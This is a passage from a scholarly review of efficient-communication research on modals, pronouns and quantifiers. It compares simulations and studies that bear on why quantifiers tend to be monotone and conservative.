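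For *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology*, Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld took their data on real languages from the catalogue they had introduced in *A Database for Modal Semantic Typology* (2022). They used the 27 languages, from 17 families, whose modals linguists had described completely. They classified meanings by force (necessity or possibility) and flavour (whether the modal concerns evidence, rules or circumstances), which gives six combinations. They counted a modal as natural if it combines its forces and flavours freely. A word that could mean only "must, given the evidence" and "may, given the rules" would not count as natural.

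In the preprint, the real languages have a mean optimality of 0.894, compared with 0.731 for a pool of 75,000 languages, nearly all of them artificial. Some real systems, such as those of Mandarin and Japanese, are further from the frontier than others. Every language on the estimated frontier contains only natural modals, and the share of natural modals correlates with optimality at 0.48, which accounts for about 23% of the variance. This pool makes the real languages look somewhat better, because the researchers added artificial languages found by searching for high complexity, high communicative cost or both.

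The table compares these results with Posdijk's. The distances are on different scales and the artificial languages are of different kinds, so even the percentages are only roughly comparable. For modals, the distance is one minus optimality.

| Domain | Languages tested | Their mean distance | Mean distance of comparison languages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 20,000 artificial, all quasi-natural | 0.053 | 0.075 | 29% |
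| Indefinite pronouns | 40 real | 0.48 | 1.55 | 69% |
| Modals | 27 real | 0.106 | 0.269 | 61% |

These studies make it more plausible that real determiners are efficient too, since they show that the hypothesis can hold for function words and that real systems can do very well when researchers can measure them. But the studies cannot replace the missing data. In the preprint on pronouns, Denić and colleagues, including Steinert-Threlkeld, write that without a suitable dataset it is impossible for now "to categorically defend the claim" that quantifiers are optimized. In the 2026 book, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik mention the quasi-natural analysis only in a footnote.

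There are also reasons why quantifiers might turn out differently. The studies of pronouns and modals each use six meanings and estimate from texts how often people need to convey each one, whereas the quantifier simulations use hundreds of models and treat them all as equally common. Overlap may matter even more, because real indefinite pronouns barely overlap while natural determiners overlap a great deal. Overlap lowers a system's score in the quantifier simulations because their speakers are literal, so a real system of determiners could score worse than its speakers' success in communicating would suggest.

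## Whether monotonicity and conservativity need their own explanation

Quasi-natural quantifiers have short formulas, and many are also monotone and conservative. A link between naturalness and optimality therefore doesn't show whether monotonicity or conservativity contributes to optimality. In a second simulation in 2021, Steinert-Threlkeld examined the two properties without favouring quasi-natural quantifiers. He scored each quantifier from 0 to 1, because a quantifier that isn't monotone can still be close to it or far from it.

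### Degrees of monotonicity and conservativity

One model is a submodel of another if it has the same M and A, and its B is the same or smaller. If an upward monotone quantifier is true in some submodel of a model, it must be true in the model itself, so anyone who knows whether it is true in a submodel has no doubt left. For other quantifiers some doubt remains. The degree of monotonicity is the share of the initial uncertainty that this knowledge removes:

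mon(Q) = 1 − H(Q|S) / H(Q)

H(Q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether Q is true in a random model. S is whether Q is true in at least one submodel, and H(Q|S) is the uncertainty about Q that remains for someone who knows S.

Suppose there are two As, and it is equally likely that none, one or both of them are in B. "Exactly one" is true in one case out of three, so the initial uncertainty is 0.918 bits. If no A is in B, the quantifier is false in every submodel, and learning this leaves no uncertainty. If one or both are in B, it is true in some submodel, because taking an A out of B turns "both" into "one". Learning this leaves one bit of uncertainty, because "one" and "both" are equally likely. This happens in two cases out of three, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits and the degree is 1 − 0.667/0.918, or about 0.27.

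In the same small world, "some" scores 1. "An even number of" scores 0, because every model has a submodel in which no A is in B, and zero is even. Knowing that the quantifier is true in some submodel therefore removes no uncertainty. For larger models of a fixed size, Steinert-Threlkeld gives 1.0 for "some", 0.7517 for "between 3 and 5" and 0.001 for "an even number of". (The main text of the 2026 book assigns 0.7517 to "some" by mistake, but its appendix has the right values.)

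The measure can give a quantifier and its negation different scores. In the small world, "an even number of" is the negation of "exactly one", but one of them scores 0 and the other 0.27. We would expect them to be equally close to monotone, because a quantifier is upward monotone if and only if its negation is downward monotone. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call for more work to validate the measure and compare it with alternatives.

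For downward monotonicity, the measure uses models with a larger B instead of submodels. Steinert-Threlkeld took the higher of the upward and downward scores for changes in B, did the same for changes in A, and averaged the two. "Most" therefore scores less than 1 even though it satisfies the universal, which concerns only the predicate.

The degree of conservativity has the same form, but S is now the quantifier's truth value after replacing B with A ∩ B. Steinert-Threlkeld also calculated a mirror-image score, which replaces A with A ∩ B, and kept the higher of the two. As a result, "only", the standard example of a non-conservative word, scores 1, the same as "every", because all Bs are in A exactly when all Bs are in A ∩ B. "Equi" still scores less than 1.

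### The random languages

For the simulation, Steinert-Threlkeld generated 20,000 languages, 2,000 of each size from one to ten words, and drew every quantifier at random from the full pool. A language's degree of monotonicity or conservativity is the average over its quantifiers. Szymanik suggested also testing the product of the two degrees, in case only languages with both properties do better.

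| Property | Correlation with optimality | 95% confidence interval | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | −0.0590 | −0.0746 to −0.0426 | 0.35% |
| Conservativity | 0.0725 | 0.0565 to 0.0883 | 0.53% |
| Product of the two | 0.0337 | 0.0171 to 0.0500 | 0.11% |

All three of these correlations are significant by the usual standard, since no interval includes zero, although Steinert-Threlkeld writes that none is. The correlation for monotonicity is negative. But all three are so small that he is right to treat them as showing no useful relationship in this sample.

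The design made weak correlations likely. The average of ten random quantifiers is usually close to the average of the whole pool, so ten-word languages differ in monotonicity only about a third as much as one-word languages do. A more serious limitation, which Steinert-Threlkeld points out, is that very few of the random languages came near the frontier. The best languages seem to lie in a sparse region that random sampling misses, and he accepts that languages there may be highly monotone and conservative.

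### The by-product argument

Steinert-Threlkeld drew from the two simulations together what he calls a strong conjecture, that the pressure for efficient communication may shape quantifier systems, and that the resulting systems may just happen to contain monotone and conservative quantifiers. The universals would still be true, but linguists would not have to explain what is special about monotone quantifiers. He suggests the same may hold for colour terms and indefinite pronouns.

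The conjecture works only if monotonicity is common near the frontier, though it may make no difference elsewhere. The random sample cannot test this because it contains hardly any languages near the frontier. The result for naturalness does not settle it either, because the published definition of "quasi-natural" includes "an even number of", which is not monotone.

The null result is therefore at best neutral, since it fits equally well with the idea that monotonicity has no communicative value of its own and the idea that efficiency has nothing to do with monotonicity. Steinert-Threlkeld says his results suggest his interpretation but do not require it. He adds that even if languages are nearly optimal, the underlying cause could be other pressures on language change, such as learning from one generation to the next.

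### Conflicting results on monotonicity

Posdijk had already measured both properties in the 80,000 languages of his thesis, where on average half of the quantifiers are quasi-natural. He used a regression to predict each language's distance from the frontier, so a negative coefficient means that a property is associated with being closer to the frontier.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Variance explained beyond the other two |
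|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | −0.0168 | 4.0% |
| Monotonicity | −0.0270 | 1.3% |
| Conservativity | +0.0106 | 0.5% |

With the other two predictors held constant, a fully monotone language is 0.027 closer to the frontier than one with a monotonicity degree of 0. This is slightly more than the average difference of 0.022 between Steinert-Threlkeld's quasi-natural and random languages, although few languages differ that much in monotonicity. The three predictors together explain 10.3% of the variance.

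Posdijk concludes that monotonicity helps and conservativity does not, and suggests that languages may be conservative for some other reason. The regression is weak evidence about conservativity because he too keeps the higher of the two mirror-image scores. By that standard, every formula on his quasi-natural list scores 1 unless it is always true or never true, so with naturalness held constant, the coefficient reflects only differences among the remaining quantifiers. His graph of average conservativity, which does not hold naturalness constant, does give his conclusion some support.

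The two samples may give different results for monotonicity because of how many models the quantifiers are true in, though neither author tests this. On Posdijk's list, the least monotone formulas are usually those with an equals sign. "Exactly six", for example, is true in only 15 of the 286 models. Formulas with > or < are true in many more models on average, and a speaker with a small language of narrow quantifiers often has nothing true to say. Monotone quantifiers could therefore do better in his sample because they are broad. In a random sample from the whole pool, non-monotone quantifiers can be broad too.

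The 2026 book contradicts the 2021 paper on monotonicity. In the book, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik print a graph adapted from the paper, with languages coloured by degree of monotonicity. They write that monotonicity increases towards the frontier and that a statistical analysis confirms the correlation, and they present this as evidence for the efficient communication hypothesis. The paper says that no such trend is immediately clear in the original graph, and the only correlation it reports for monotonicity is −0.0590.

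The book gives no coefficient and describes no new sample or reanalysis. *Unnatural Language Semantics* (Steinert-Threlkeld 2022), the slides for a talk in Gothenburg, repeats the figures from the paper and lists other sampling procedures as future work. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik may have had in mind a sample like Posdijk's, which would probably give a positive correlation, or they may have run an analysis they do not describe. Without such an analysis, the 2021 paper does not support the book's claim.

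This affects the book's wider argument. The book lists three explanations that would each be sufficient for monotonicity. One is that languages closer to the frontier have more monotone quantifiers, and the other two concern learning.

### Ease of learning

In 2019, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained neural networks to judge whether sentences with invented determiners were true of a sequence of objects. Each network learned two meanings at once, "at least 4" and the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2". Over 30 runs, the networks regularly reached 95% accuracy on "at least 4" first. The result was the same when the downward monotone "at most 3" replaced "at least 4".

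A result from two pairs might depend on the choice of pairs. According to the book, Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) therefore tested a much wider range of quantifiers and found that the more monotone ones were easier to learn. The 2021 simulation showed no such graded relationship for efficiency.

A preference in individual learners does not by itself explain what ends up in a language. In 2021, Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore simulated iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the one before. They ran 300 generations of ten neural networks, starting with random quantifiers, which are very unlikely to be close to monotone. Each network learned from a limited number of its parent's judgements, made some mistakes and passed on the result. With many combinations of data quantity and training time, the quantifiers became almost fully monotone. The simulation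 thus describes a process by which a language could acquire monotone quantifiers, whereas the efficiency simulations only compare finished languages.

The evidence from people is thinner but mostly agrees. The book reports that Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) taught adults an invented determiner, and that participants did better learning "at least 3" than "between 3 and 6" or "an even number of". The advantage for meanings that satisfy the universals also held for participants who learned without an explicit strategy or who matched the new word to the wrong familiar one. This counts against the explanation that adults, who already know monotone determiners, might just look for a familiar meaning. In an earlier study by Chemla and colleagues, baboons learned rules like "between 3 and 5" as easily as monotone ones, and both more easily than rules with gaps. This suggests that the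 preference does not depend on language, but also that it may not be for monotonicity in the strict sense.

In his 2022 slides, however, Steinert-Threlkeld cites a master's thesis by Devin Johnson suggesting that quantifiers that satisfy the universals to a higher degree are not easier for a Bayesian learner, which updates the probabilities of competing hypotheses as it sees examples. If this is right, the advantage depends on the kind of learner. Neural networks are then good evidence only if the same things are hard for them as for people, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik acknowledge that nobody has established this.

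### Simplicity without informativeness

Monotone quantifiers may be common simply because they have short descriptions. In *Quantifiers satisfying semantic universals have shorter minimal description length*, Van de Pol and colleagues generated 24,632 quantifiers with up to five operators, including order-dependent ones like "the first three". They tested whether the length of a quantifier's shortest formula predicts which universals it satisfies. For each universal, the odds of satisfying it fell by about 14% when length increased by one standard deviation.

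In a second set of 22,287 quantifiers with up to seven operators and no order-dependent ones, the reduction was about 34% for monotonicity and 24% for conservativity. These are clear tendencies, but many short formulas violate the universals and many long ones satisfy them. Van de Pol and colleagues claim only that simplicity partially explains the universals. Conservative quantifiers were actually more complex than the others when measured by approximate Kolmogorov complexity.

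Posdijk's thesis contains some indirect support for the idea that simplicity explains monotonicity. In his graph, monotonicity is high mainly along the part of the frontier where languages are simplest, whereas naturalness is also high along the informative part. If monotonicity helped speakers to be informative, one would expect it to be high there too.

But formula length doesn't always distinguish monotone quantifiers from non-monotone ones. "Exactly three" (|A ∩ B| = 3) is just as short as "more than three" (|A ∩ B| > 3), and only the second is monotone. Ease of learning may explain monotonicity better. The book cites a follow-up analysis of Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld's data in which ease of learning predicted the degree of monotonicity better than formula length did, and explained variance that length did not. Ease of learning and formula length are hard to separate completely,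 because logically complex concepts also tend to be harder for neural networks to learn.

### Conservativity as an effect of sentence structure

Conservativity fits none of these explanations well. The 2019 networks learned conservative and non-conservative quantifiers equally fast. That may be because Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's encoding of the models gave the noun and the predicate the same status. A later study, listed in the 2022 slides, tested whether an uneven distribution of training examples could produce a preference for conservative quantifiers, and found that it could not.

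Whether people learn a conservative quantifier more easily than a non-conservative one depends on the sentence. Ramotowska and colleagues taught adults either the conservative "not all" or the non-conservative "not only", using sentences like "Gleeb of the circles are red". They learned "not all" better, and only a handful learned "not only" at all. An earlier experiment by Ramotowska without the "of the" construction found no such difference. The two meanings have equally short formulas, so simplicity does not explain the advantage.

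This pattern makes sense if conservativity comes from the way sentences are built. In one family of theories, the grammar in effect interprets "Det students passed" as "Det students are students who passed". The predicate then contributes only A ∩ B, the set of students who passed, so the sentence is conservative whatever the determiner means. "Equi students are at the park" would mean that the number of students equals the number of students at the park, which is what "every" expresses. A determiner meaning "only" would make every sentence containing it trivially true, and some of these theories assume that languages block such words.

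In another family of theories, a determiner first restricts attention to the things its noun describes and then specifies how many of them fit the predicate. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik support this view with experiments by Knowlton and colleagues, which suggest that speakers represent the noun's objects as a set, but not the predicate's. A speaker who thinks this way has no way to compare the number of students with the number of people at the park.

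Both theories predict that phrases like "all but five" are conservative too, as linguists often claim. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conclude that conservativity is probably not a constraint on word meanings. This gives conservativity a separate explanation, contrary to the 2021 conjecture, and that explanation seems better supported than the alternatives. It is also compatible with conservativity making no difference to efficiency.

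### Convexity and what the simulations can show

Researchers have recently asked a similar question about convexity, a more general property than monotonicity. A meaning is convex if it includes everything between any two things it includes. Every monotone quantifier is convex, and so is "between three and nine", but "an even number of" is not. Convexity also applies to colour terms, where a convex term that covers two shades covers all the shades between them.

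The 2026 book summarizes three studies of whether convexity and efficiency go together:

- Koshevoy and Szymanik (2025) found that the degree of convexity is highly correlated with closeness to the frontier.
- Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) showed that neither property logically implies the other. Efficiency was better at telling real colour systems from hypothetical variants, and convexity added little.
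- Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) asked when the two go together, using colour terms and a range of artificial domains. They identified two key factors, one of which is the distribution of what people need to talk about.

These results make it plausible that efficiency could favour monotone quantifiers under some conditions but not others. The quantifier simulations have used only a uniform distribution of needs, and a different distribution might change the correlation with monotonicity even if the sampling stayed the same.

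Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe most of the explanations in their book as "how-possibly" explanations, which show that a general pressure could produce a universal but not that it did. Such explanations are enough to show that linguists need not assume an innate constraint on determiners. But they cannot show whether learning, simplicity or efficiency is responsible, since simple languages tend to be easy to learn and efficient ones tend to be simple.

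They propose separating these pressures by removing them one at a time from a model that includes them all. A pressure is necessary if the model cannot distinguish real systems from unattested ones without it. Researchers would have to choose the unattested systems in advance so that they could not adjust the comparison to fit the answer. They could also run a version with people, who would first learn an invented vocabulary, then use it with a partner and finally teach it to someone new. If monotone meanings became more common only at the second stage, that would be evidence that communication plays a role. If people already favoured them at the first stage, communication might not be needed.
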